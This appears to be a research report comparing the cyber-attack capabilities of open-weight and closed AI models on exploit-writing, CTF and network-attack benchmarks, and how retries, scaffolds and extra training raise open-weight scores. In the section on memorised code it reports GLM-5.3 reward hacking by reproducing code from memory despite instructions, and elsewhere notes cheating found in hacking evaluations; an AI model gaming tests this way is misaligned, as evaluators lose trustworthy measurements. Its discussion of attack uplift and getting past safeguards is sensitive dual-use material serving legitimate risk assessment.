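UK AISI and CAISI say only that they ran a selective set of tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". CAISI had run DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but it could not do the same with Kimi K3 until Moonshot published the weights. Limited time or capacity is a more likely reason for the selective testing than keeping the tests secret, because the results came out a week after the model. Secrecy can't be the whole reason, since CAISI's 285 CTF challenges are public.

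Kimi K3's ExploitBench score is a poor predictor of how it would have done on CTF challenges. In CAISI's earlier tests, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were less than 3 points apart on ExploitBench but 22 points apart on the CTF set. Kimi K3 might have solved about as many CTF challenges as GLM-5.2, or considerably more.

In July, AISI said that it intended to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public. That test would have included AISI's narrow cyber tasks and could have supplied the missing CTF score. Moonshot did publish the weights, under a custom licence, according to TechInformed, but as of late October AISI's list of publications included no fuller test. The two institutes updated their joint assessment on 12 August, but its ExploitBench scores match those Shen had reported on 24 July. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and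 colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI assessed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, in September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. That ranks GLM-5.3 above Kimi K3 but does not provide a CTF score for Kimi K3.

### What 41 flaws can show

CAISI also rated Kimi K3 on its combined scale of hacking ability. It based other models' ratings on several benchmarks but Kimi K3's on ExploitBench alone, so Kimi K3's rating has a wider margin of error.

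By a rough calculation, Kimi K3's 32% would have a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way if the 16 capabilities for each flaw were independent. If they always succeeded or failed together, each flaw would in effect count as one result, and the margin would be about 14 points. The capabilities are partly linked, because a model that can't crash the browser is unlikely to take it over, so the true margin is somewhere in between. GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% in CAISI's report of 8 July to 24.4% in the joint assessment. Chance could therefore account for much of Kimi K3's 8-point lead over GLM-5.2 on this test, although its lead on the range makes that less likely. The 44-point gap to the American models is too large to be due to chance.

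A margin of error also does not account for exploit writing being only one part of hacking. If Kimi K3 is better at attacking websites or breaking ciphers than at exploiting browsers, its rating is too low, and more attempts at the same 41 flaws would not correct it.

### Testing the American models without their safeguards

As in CAISI's earlier tests, the evaluators switched off the American models' system-level safeguards. Kimi K3 kept whatever safeguards it had, but they did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Refusals therefore probably had little effect on either side's scores, which makes this a fair comparison of skill.

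The comparison is less fair as a measure of what an attacker could use. Public versions of the American models have their safeguards on, so an ordinary customer could not expect 76% on ExploitBench without getting around them. For someone without special access, the practical advantage of a closed model is therefore smaller than 44 points, and Kimi K3 might be more useful for some attacks. The institutes published no scores with the safeguards on, so nobody can calculate the practical advantage from their results.

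### "Far behind" and able to attack a network

Press reports gave quite different impressions of the assessment. Shen wrote that Kimi K3 "trails far behind" its American rivals and that this challenged Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese models. TechInformed began its report with the simulated attack, which Kimi K3 completed in one of ten attempts.

Kimi K3 was "far behind" the best closed models, two of which had completed the attack in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. But it did complete the attack, and the danger it poses to companies with vulnerable networks doesn't depend on whether better models exist. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it to and gave it a foothold in the network.

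Kimi K3's success rate is much less certain. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who can try ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. But repeated failures on a real network could alert its defenders, and the simulated network had none. Its designers had also built in a route to the goal, which a real network may not have.

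The completed attempt is also in some doubt. Two days before publishing the Kimi K3 results, AISI reported finding cheating in all its hacking evaluations. The joint assessment does not mention any check of how Kimi K3 reached the end.

### The lag on the simulated attack

The institutes gave no lag in months for Kimi K3, but it can be estimated from AISI's results for earlier closed models. In April, AISI reported that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps of "The Last Ones" and that Mythos Preview averaged 22. Kimi K3 averaged 17. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so Kimi K3 trailed by between 3.3 and 5.3 months. A straight line between the two closed models' scores reaches 17 steps in mid-February, which gives a lag of about five months. Counting from the promised date for the weights instead of the model's first release would add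 11 days.

Kimi K3's average depends heavily on its one completed attempt. If that attempt counted as 32 steps, the other nine averaged about 15, slightly fewer than the overall average of Opus 4.6, a model from February. But Opus 4.6 had never completed the attack in AISI's tests, and the first model to complete it was Mythos Preview, in April.

The results vary so much that the average of ten attempts has a standard error of at least 1.7 steps. Kimi K3's true average could easily be below Opus 4.6's, and chance could also explain much of the difference from Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2, with 11 steps, had performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was almost eight months old when Kimi K3 came out. The best estimate of the lag is therefore five months, but anything from three to almost eight months is plausible.

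The steps also get harder. TechInformed notes that the later ones require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. They include attacking the systems that a company uses to build and distribute its software. The eleven or so steps between Kimi K3 and the leading American models therefore represent more than a third of the work, and fitting a straight line to step counts gives only a rough date for its performance.

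ExploitBench gives a weaker bound, consistent with this estimate. Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, 25 points above Kimi K3, so Kimi K3 trailed by at least 3.3 months on exploit writing as well. There is no upper bound because CAISI has published no ExploitBench score for a closed model older than Mythos Preview. The results are also consistent with the lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI measured for GLM-5.2, and are too uncertain to show that the lag had shortened.

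### Training on other models' outputs

In July, Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using large-scale "distillation" to help build Kimi K3, by training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that training on Claude's answers could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks and poorly at writing exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a developer who collected Claude's answers would get plenty of material on programming, general knowledge and multi-step tasks, but little on exploits. A model trained on that material would share Claude's strengths except in the blocked subjects. The evaluators tested the American models with those filters off.

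The mechanism is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 at all, and that some credited Kimi K3's technical innovations instead. The hacking scores don't settle whether Moonshot distilled Fable 5, because Kimi K3 would show the same pattern if Moonshot had put little effort into training it to write exploits. The distillation theory needs that assumption too, because Moonshot could have trained Kimi K3 on its own exploits no matter how many of Claude's answers it used.

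GLM-5.3 shows how much such training can matter. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, although Z.ai had not changed the base model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had let the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. A low score on exploit writing can therefore come from a lack of practice, and does not necessarily show where the model's other skills came from. GLM-5.2 had also failed to run arbitrary code on any of the 41 flaws, so the model Kratsios accused was not the only one with that result.

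A later announcement from Moonshot is a further, weaker reason for doubt. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that in October the company said it had removed hacking-related data and practice environments from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. That suggests Moonshot had such material before. If it trained Kimi K3 on that material, the model's hacking skill did not depend only on what Claude was willing to answer.

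Kimi K3's training data or Anthropic's records of how customers used Claude would be much stronger evidence. The joint assessment covered only hacking, so another approach would be to test Kimi K3 on other subjects that Anthropic's classifiers block, such as dangerous biology. The distillation theory predicts unusually low scores there too, which a simple lack of hacking practice would not explain.

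## GLM-5.3 and the question of whether it matched Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, a month after Kimi K3 came out. The company reported that the model beat leading American models on CyberGym, a test in which models trigger flaws in software. According to Axios, Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so capable at hacking that it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the weights were out by 29 August.

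In late September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that models with hacking skills like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and gave GLM-5.3 as their example. Press reports had made a similar claim about GLM-5.2 in June, but CAISI's tests contradicted it. Outside tests of GLM-5.3 come much closer to supporting the claim. The model was roughly level with Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, but clearly behind it on a broader exploit-writing test. Neither Z.ai's own table nor press reports of the outside tests include any CTF scores.

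### No CTF score to compare

Mythos Preview solved 65.6% of CAISI's 285 CTF challenges, or about 187, and GLM-5.2 solved 112. GLM-5.3 would have to solve about 75 more than GLM-5.2 to match Mythos Preview. In separate tests, UK AISI reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Exploit-writing scores are a poor substitute for a CTF result here, as they were for Kimi K3. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, for instance, ranked in opposite order on CAISI's CTF set and ExploitBench. According to Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, the model's extra training over GLM-5.2 improved exploitation more than any other hacking skill. That should help with CTF challenges that involve attacking a program, but it may do little for those about ciphers or websites.

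### Why a high CyberGym score may not carry over

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks based on already repaired flaws in open-source software. In the standard version, the model receives a short description of a flaw and the program's source code from before the repair. It has to write an input that crashes the unrepaired program but not the repaired one.

For example, an image viewer might set aside memory for 100 pixels but copy in as many as the file contains. A model could pass by writing a file with 500 pixels, which overruns that memory and crashes the viewer. An attacker would have to go much further and arrange the extra data so that the viewer runs the attacker's commands instead of crashing.

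Z.ai's own results show how much this difference matters:

| Model | Weights | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym tasks in 2 hours | ExploitGym tasks in 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 84.5% | 54.4% | 105 | 130 |
| Mythos 5 | Closed | 83.8% | 78.0% | 181 | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 83.6% | 76.5% | 216 | 293 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 80.0% | 32.2% | 36 | 70 |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 78.1% | 40.0% | 80 | 120 |
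| GLM-5.2 | Open | 77.2% | 24.4% | 29 | 39 |

Z.ai labels the second row Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with safeguards, but Baptista and Chen report the same figures for Mythos 5.

Only about 7 points separate the best and worst of these models on CyberGym, compared with 54 on ExploitBench. Most strong models can now crash the program, which is only the first stage of an attack. In May, Anthropic found that every model it tested on ExploitBench could reach or trigger the flaws, but only Claude models from Opus 4.6 onwards made progress with the next stage, according to a Chinese-language summary by jixiaxue (2026). Epoch AI describes a similar problem in the spring, when the best models had almost completed some tests, and the results hid how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

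GLM-5.3's lead over Mythos 5 on CyberGym is about 11 tasks out of 1,507, which chance could easily explain. Z.ai also ran the test itself, with one attempt per task and no time limit. In addition, a crash does not always reveal a useful flaw. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that manual checking confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws from the 759 raw crashes reported in the paper introducing CyberGym.

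### Three sets of ExploitBench results

Z.ai, CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute each tested GLM-5.3 on the 41 V8 flaws in ExploitBench. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and the Japanese institute published its own on 30 October. The Japanese institute's results and CAISI's score come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

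| Tester | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Attempts per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 54.4% | 24.4% | 40.0% | Best of three |
| CAISI (September) | About 61% | – | – | Best of three |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 52.1% | 21.0% | 32.6% | One |

None of the three scores was published with a new result for Mythos Preview, so the comparison depends on earlier tests. CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57.2% in July. gentic.news reports that it averaged 9.55 of the 16 capabilities (60%) when it worked alone and 9.90 (62%) with hints. jixiaxue describes the hints as automatic prompts to keep working or to finish in time. Anthropic itself ran the tests behind those averages and gave the records to the benchmark's authors to check.

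CAISI scored GLM-5.3 at 61% and Mythos Preview at 57.2%, but it may have changed how it calculates scores in between. Its score for GLM-5.2 rose from 21.4% to 24.4% during July, as would happen if it switched from averaging three attempts to counting the best of them. If such a switch raised Mythos Preview's score by as many points or by the same proportion, the score would be between 60% and 65%, about level with GLM-5.3 or slightly ahead.

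The Japanese results don't have this problem because each model had one attempt per flaw. The institute scored GLM-5.2 at 21.0%, almost the same as CAISI's first figure, so the two setups appear comparable for that model. The institute's score for GLM-5.3 is 5 points below CAISI's July score for Mythos Preview, a gap that chance could explain because the test had only 41 flaws. GLM-5.3 was probably level with Mythos Preview on this test or a little behind.

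It is less clear that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at the hardest stage, running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.3 did this on 7 of the 41 flaws in the Japanese test, with one attempt at each. Mythos Preview did it on 21, but it had six attempts at each flaw, three with the extra prompts and three without. With six attempts, GLM-5.3 would still have succeeded on only seven flaws if it solved the same ones every time, or on about 28 if it had an equal chance on every flaw. The true figure is probably in between, so the results can't show which model was better at this stage. They do show a large improvement over GLM-5.2, which never ran arbitrary code. The top tier also includes taking control of what the program does next. GLM-5.3 reached that tier on eight flaws, and Opus 4.8 reached it on only one.

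GLM-5.3 was also much cheaper to run. The Japanese institute estimated that one attempt at all 41 flaws cost $679. gentic.news gives $36,428 per run for Mythos Preview. Even if that figure covers three attempts at each flaw, Mythos Preview cost about 18 times as much per attempt.

### How the test setup nearly hid GLM-5.3's skill

In the Japanese institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16 (4%), well below its predecessor's 2.80. The logs showed that GLM-5.3 scored so low because it had never used the grading tool on 32 of the 41 flaws, so any exploit it had written for them earned no points.

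The institute then changed three settings in the scaffold. It sent the model its earlier reasoning in each round, kept that reasoning in the running record, and explicitly switched on reasoning mode. With these changes, GLM-5.3 called the grading tool 181 times instead of 19, and its score rose to 8.34. GLM-5.2 gained much less, rising from 2.80 to 3.37. The institute made all three changes at once, so it can't tell which mattered most.

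An evaluator who stopped at the first result would have concluded that GLM-5.3 was worse than GLM-5.2. A scaffold that doesn't suit an open-weight model can therefore make its lag look much longer than it is. The institute's Opus 4.8 score was 5.5 points below CAISI's, so adjustments might have raised the closed model's score too.

### ExploitGym and Anthropic's own test

ExploitGym also tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but it has far more tasks (869 in Z.ai's version) and a time limit. A successful attack produces a flag, so ExploitGym is the closest of these tests to a CTF. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview. According to jixiaxue, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags with two hours per task, 157 of them through the intended flaw.

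GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours, a third fewer than Mythos Preview's 157, and only 130 in six hours. If Z.ai counted every flag, including those that GLM-5.3 captured through other flaws, its results should be compared with Mythos Preview's 226, which makes the gap larger. Differences in setup may explain some of the gap, but Z.ai reported the GLM-5.3 figures itself and had little reason to make its model look worse.

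The time limit makes ExploitGym partly a test of speed. Z.ai calculated each model's working time from a typical output speed, which was 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 could therefore write almost three times as much in the same time, so its lead over Kimi K3 overstates the difference in skill.

Anthropic's analysis of 29 September was more favourable to GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model developed working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. The article doesn't specify the version of Mythos, but Mythos Preview is more likely because Mythos 5 was far ahead of GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. Anthropic would have needed more than 2,000 attempts by each model to be confident that the 2-point difference was real.

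Anthropic competes with Z.ai and might want to play down its model, but it also had a reason to emphasise the danger. It had restricted access to Mythos Preview because it expected such skills to spread, and it criticised GLM-5.3 for weak safeguards. The government results support Anthropic's main finding about capability. In CAISI's testing, GLM-5.3 scored near Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. The Japanese institute, which had no product to sell, found that GLM-5.3 could produce working exploits and clearly beat Opus 4.8. These results don't confirm that GLM-5.3 nearly equals Mythos Preview on other kinds of software, where Z.ai's ExploitGym figures suggest a wider gap.

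### Long attacks and attacks on Firefox

Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out an attack with many stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company ran the officially released model on 13 scenarios from CyScenarioBench. The scenarios drew on real incidents and required the model to choose a route, coordinate steps that depended on each other and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In the successful attacks, it used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, then moved through the network and coordinated work on several machines.

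Leading closed models were still well ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical. Irregular had seen the same kind of progress in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GPT-5.2 was the first to complete such scenarios, GLM-5.3 trailed by about eight months at most. The reported results include no score for Mythos Preview, so they can't show whether GLM-5.3 matched it at long attacks. Mythos Preview's success in "The Last Ones" doesn't allow a comparison either, because reports of the GLM-5.3 evaluations include no attempt at that range.

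*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on current software instead of a benchmark. Mozilla publishes the code of security fixes for its Firefox browser before it sends them to users. GLM-5.3 worked out from that code what the fixes repaired, and built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, with up to 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing for each.

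These attacks required more than one flaw because Firefox's protections stopped the first exploit from reaching the file. GLM-5.3 had to add further stages, which for the most recent versions included a previously unpublished flaw. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on computing. This fits the Japanese institute's caution that ExploitBench tests V8 alone, without the other protections of a full browser.

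The Firefox result shows that GLM-5.3's skill extends beyond benchmarks, but Ament and colleagues did not run Mythos Preview under the same conditions. They also note that Anthropic had shown Mythos doing similar work on Windows, whose source code is not public. They had not tested open-weight models on that task.

### What memorised code does to the scores

Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that evaluators had deliberately added to open-source code. The test turned out to have a weakness, because a model that remembers the original code can spot the change without working out why it is dangerous. Pogorelec reports that remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined.

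The instructions for those tests did not forbid this. In separate tests, Irregular told the model not to write out code from memory, but GLM-5.3 repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular called this reward hacking, which means getting the result a test rewards while evading what the test was meant to measure.

Because of the violations, no score from those separate tests is a valid measure of what GLM-5.3 can do while following the rules. The effect on the bug-finding score is harder to judge, because memory gave GLM-5.3 the first clue in some runs but only supported a finding it had already made in others. The true success rate could be anywhere from about a fifth of the measured rate, if every run that used memory would have failed without it, to the full measured rate, if none would have.

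Real attackers would not care whether GLM-5.3 broke an evaluator's rule, but this kind of memory would help them less than it helped in the test, because the code the model remembers usually contains the flaw they are looking for. CyberGym and ExploitBench use old flaws, so models may have seen solutions in training, as with old CTF challenges. Z.ai's restrictions on web access could not prevent models from recalling those solutions.

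Irregular had seen closed models rely on memory too, so it is unclear whether memorization makes the gap look smaller or larger. Irregular did not report the problem in the 13 attack scenarios, and the three completed attacks remain good evidence. Memorization is less of a problem for the Firefox attacks, because those versions of Firefox came out after GLM-5.3 and the model had to work from new fixes.

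### How long GLM-5.3 took to match Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the date of *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 after 4.2 months and released its weights within 4.7 months. The 4.2-month figure better measures how quickly Z.ai caught up, because the model already existed in August, while the 4.7-month figure better measures how long it took before anyone could run such a model privately.

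| Test | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 | Did GLM-5.3 match it? | Time to match (announcement / weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 65.6% | No reported score | Unknown | More than 2.3 months |
| UK AISI expert tasks | 73% | No reported score | Unknown | More than 2.3 months |
| CyberGym | No score in Z.ai's table | 84.5% | Probably | At most 4.2 / 4.7 months |
| ExploitBench, overall | 57–62% | 52–61% | Roughly | About 4.2 / 4.7 months |
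| ExploitBench, running any code | 21 of 41 flaws, six attempts | 7 of 41 flaws, one attempt | Not shown | Unknown |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 157 tasks | 105 tasks | No | More than 4.2 / 4.7 months |
| Anthropic's exploit test | 14% | 12% | Nearly | About 4.2 / 4.7 months, if the difference is chance |
| CyScenarioBench | No reported score | 3 of 13 scenarios | Unknown | Unknown |

The CTF bounds come from GLM-5.2, which was released 2.3 months after Mythos Preview and did not match it. The CyberGym entry depends on the assumption that Mythos Preview did no better on that test than its successor, Mythos 5.

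CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed leading American systems by about four months, according to AsiaOne. Four months before the announcement was mid-April, a week after Mythos Preview, so the estimate is consistent with GLM-5.3 roughly matching it. Four months before the release of the weights was the end of April, shortly after GPT-5.5 came out. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for the same model.

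After August, no open-weight model had yet matched Mythos Preview on ExploitGym. Ament and colleagues wrote that early results for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggested it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work, and that its weights were due in early November. Even if it matched Mythos Preview's 157 tasks, the time to match would be about seven months.

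## What extra training and better tools add to open-weight scores

Most published estimates of the lag are based on open-weight models as their developers released them. But anyone who has the weights can train a model further and give it better software or more attempts. Z.ai, for example, produced GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2's base model, and the new model scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. Researchers outside the Chinese labs have tried extra training on CTF challenges, with mixed results.

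### Training Qwen on solved challenges

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 9,464 examples of an AI agent working through CTF challenges. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, by the same team, got similar results with only 486 examples. Both studies tested models on 323 challenges from three public sets: Cybench, NYU CTF Bench, and InterCode-CTF, which comes from a competition for high-school students. The table gives the scores from the CTF-Dojo study.

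| Model | Weights | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | All 323 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, as released | Open | 65.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, 486 examples | Open | 83.5% | 10.4% | 17.5% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, 9,464 examples | Open | 82.4% | 13.5% | 17.5% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | Open | 82.5% | 6.2% | 27.5% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 81.3% | 14.1% | 17.5% | 33.4% |
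| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Closed | 85.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Closed | 86.8% | 18.2% | 30.0% | 39.0% |

With the larger training set, Qwen3-32B solved 37 more challenges, which cut its gap with Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 49 to 12. Chance could explain the remaining gap. Smaller models also improved, with Qwen3-8B rising from 13.3% to 23.2%, slightly above Qwen3-32B without the extra training.

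The 11.4-point gain is hard to convert into months because no closed model in the table scored near 22%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 1.8 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out four months earlier, and at that pace Qwen's gain would equal more than two years of progress. But Zhuo and colleagues give Claude 3.7 Sonnet 43.3% in the earlier study, not 39.0%, and with that score the gain would equal about eight months. Both estimates are probably too high, because closed models had already solved most of InterCode-CTF and had little room left to improve on it.

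The training raised the best open-weight score in the table by much less, because DeepSeek V3 had already reached 30.3% in March 2025. The trained Qwen model beat that by only 3.1 points, or ten challenges. At the faster pace of closed progress, a gain of that size takes about two months, and the trained model appeared more than four months after DeepSeek V3. On Cybench, the hardest of the three sets for human competitors, DeepSeek V3 still solved more tasks than the trained Qwen model, 11 to seven. The study shows that training can bring a small model up to the level of a much larger one, but not that it shortened the lag of open-weight models as a group.

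CTF-Dojo's 658 challenges come from pwn.college, the platform that also supplied the 285 challenges in CAISI's CTF-Archive-Diamond. A model trained on CTF-Dojo may already have been trained on many of CAISI's test challenges, so a high score on them would be weak evidence of skill.

### OpenAI's attempt to improve gpt-oss

OpenAI had far more resources when it tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. Before the model's release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained its larger version on 264 CTF challenges. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They then tested the trained model on professional-level challenges left out of the training.

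The score rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's closed model o3. The team also tried other kinds of training and ways of choosing among several answers, but none added more than four percentage points. On Cybench, the best closed score in CAISI's results rose by more than 10 points a month in the summer of 2025, a pace at which gaining four points would take less than two weeks.

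The comparison with o3 also adds to CAISI's results, which did not include that model. o3 came out 3.6 months before gpt-oss, so if its lead in OpenAI's tests was real, gpt-oss trailed by at least 3.6 months on those challenges, even after the extra training.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the small gain to two things. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so training it to comply could not raise its score. It also failed mostly for reasons not specific to hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively in these general skills. Qwen3-32B may have had more room to improve.

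OpenAI had an interest in this result, because it supported its decision to release the model. The study also had limits that could have kept the score down. The training set was small, the scaffold was simple, and the team did not give DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen models the same training. This well-funded attempt gained little, but the study does not show that every such attempt would.

### Larger gains in 2026

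*CyberFactory* (2026) reports a much larger gain on CyberGym, the program-crashing test. Extra training raised a Qwen 3.5 model's score from 29.6% to 58.1% with one hour per task. In the same scaffold, GLM-5.2 scored 43.3% and Kimi K2.7 scored 51.7%. All of these models are open-weight, so the results don't show how many months they trail closed models. Scores here also depend heavily on the setup. GLM-5.2 scored 77.2% when Z.ai ran CyberGym with no time limit.

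GLM-5.3 is the only case where the gain can be converted into months of closed-model progress with some confidence. CAISI estimates that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from early February 2026 and GLM-5.3 matched those from mid-April, so Z.ai's further training added the equivalent of a little over two months of that progress. But GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2, and closed models improved by about as much in that time, so the lag stayed at about four months.

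### Gains from retries and better scaffolds

An attacker can also improve results cheaply without much training. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave a hypothetical attacker eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, costing less than $36, to improve Qwen2.5-32B-Coder's results on 36 InterCode-CTF challenges. The success rate rose from 58% to more than 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%.

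Much of that gain came from counting differently. The starting rate is for a single attempt, while the final rate counts a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. Letting the model revise its own instructions after each failure worked best, and simple retries also helped considerably. Further training on just 33 of the model's own successful attempts also raised its score, but too much training made its attempts more alike, so retries became less useful.

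Retries are realistic when an attacker has a private copy of the target, such as a program to reverse-engineer, but much less useful against a live login page that locks the account after a few failures. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of their professional set, and thought that many attempts would deter anyone trying to stay hidden.

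*CyberEvolver* separates the effect of a better scaffold from the effect of retries. Its software examines each failed attempt and rewrites parts of the scaffold before the next, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The table shows the results for four open-weight models on NYU CTF Bench.

| Model | One attempt | 16 attempts, fixed scaffold | Up to 16 attempts, self-revising scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
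| Kimi K2.5 | 30.4% | 39.6% | 54.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 17.7% | 22.4% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5% | 20.3% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.5% | 20.3% | 29.2% |

Retries alone added 9 points to Kimi K2.5's score, and the self-revising scaffold added another 15, bringing it to 54.7%. That is between the scores that Merves and colleagues reported for Gemini 3 Pro (52%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (59%), which were released about two months before Kimi K2.5. Neither closed model had the self-revising scaffold, so the comparison is unfair and doesn't establish a lag of only two months. With D-CIPHER, the scaffold that Merves and colleagues extended for their own tests, Kimi K2.5 solved 42.2% in four attempts. That is about 10 points below Gemini 3 Pro and 17 below Claude Opus 4.5, though the two setups still differ.

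### Limits on turns, tokens and money

A limit on how long a model may work can also make it look less capable than it is. Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) studied this with 19 open-weight and seven closed models in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*. CTI-REALM tests defensive work rather than CTF skill. A model reads a report about an attack, searches computer logs for signs of it, and writes a rule to detect it.

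The benchmark normally allows 70 messages per task, and a model that runs out scores zero, even if it has completed parts of the task. DeepSeek V4 Flash ran out on 12 of the 50 tasks. With a higher limit, its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 out of 1. GLM-5.3-flash, a cheaper version of GLM-5.3, gained more and came first with 0.74, ahead of Kimi K3 with 0.72 and the best closed model, Grok 4.6, with 0.71.

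Raising the message limit helped some open-weight models catch up, but the best open-weight and closed models were already level at 70 messages. Kimi K3 led GPT-5.6 Sol there by 0.01, far less than the margin of error. The ranking at the higher limit is also uncertain, because a second run of GLM-5.3-flash scored only 0.70.

This result can't be applied to attacks, because Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on CTI-REALM but less than half as high on ExploitBench. The warning about limits does apply to CTF tests, where a tight limit would also penalise a model that works slowly.

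Raising the token limit has not favoured open-weight models in UK AISI's hacking tests. Models solved about 8% of its narrow tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, four times the usual limit. But when AISI raised the limit to 50 million, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same closed models as before, so either both groups gained about equally or neither gained much.

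On long simulated attacks, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that each tenfold increase in computing adds a similar amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. But some models can't use the extra computing. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a model that regularly reached its token limit on Cybench gained almost nothing from a higher one. Raising the limit could therefore widen the gap between open-weight and closed models.

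Comparing models at equal token limits hides the price advantage of open-weight models. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6, an attacker could make almost two with GLM-5.2 or 71 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, 71 attempts would give the attacker about a three in four chance of succeeding at least once. But DeepSeek V4 Pro stalled early in "The Last Ones", and more attempts don't help if the model can never get past a certain step.

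### Whether closed models gain as much

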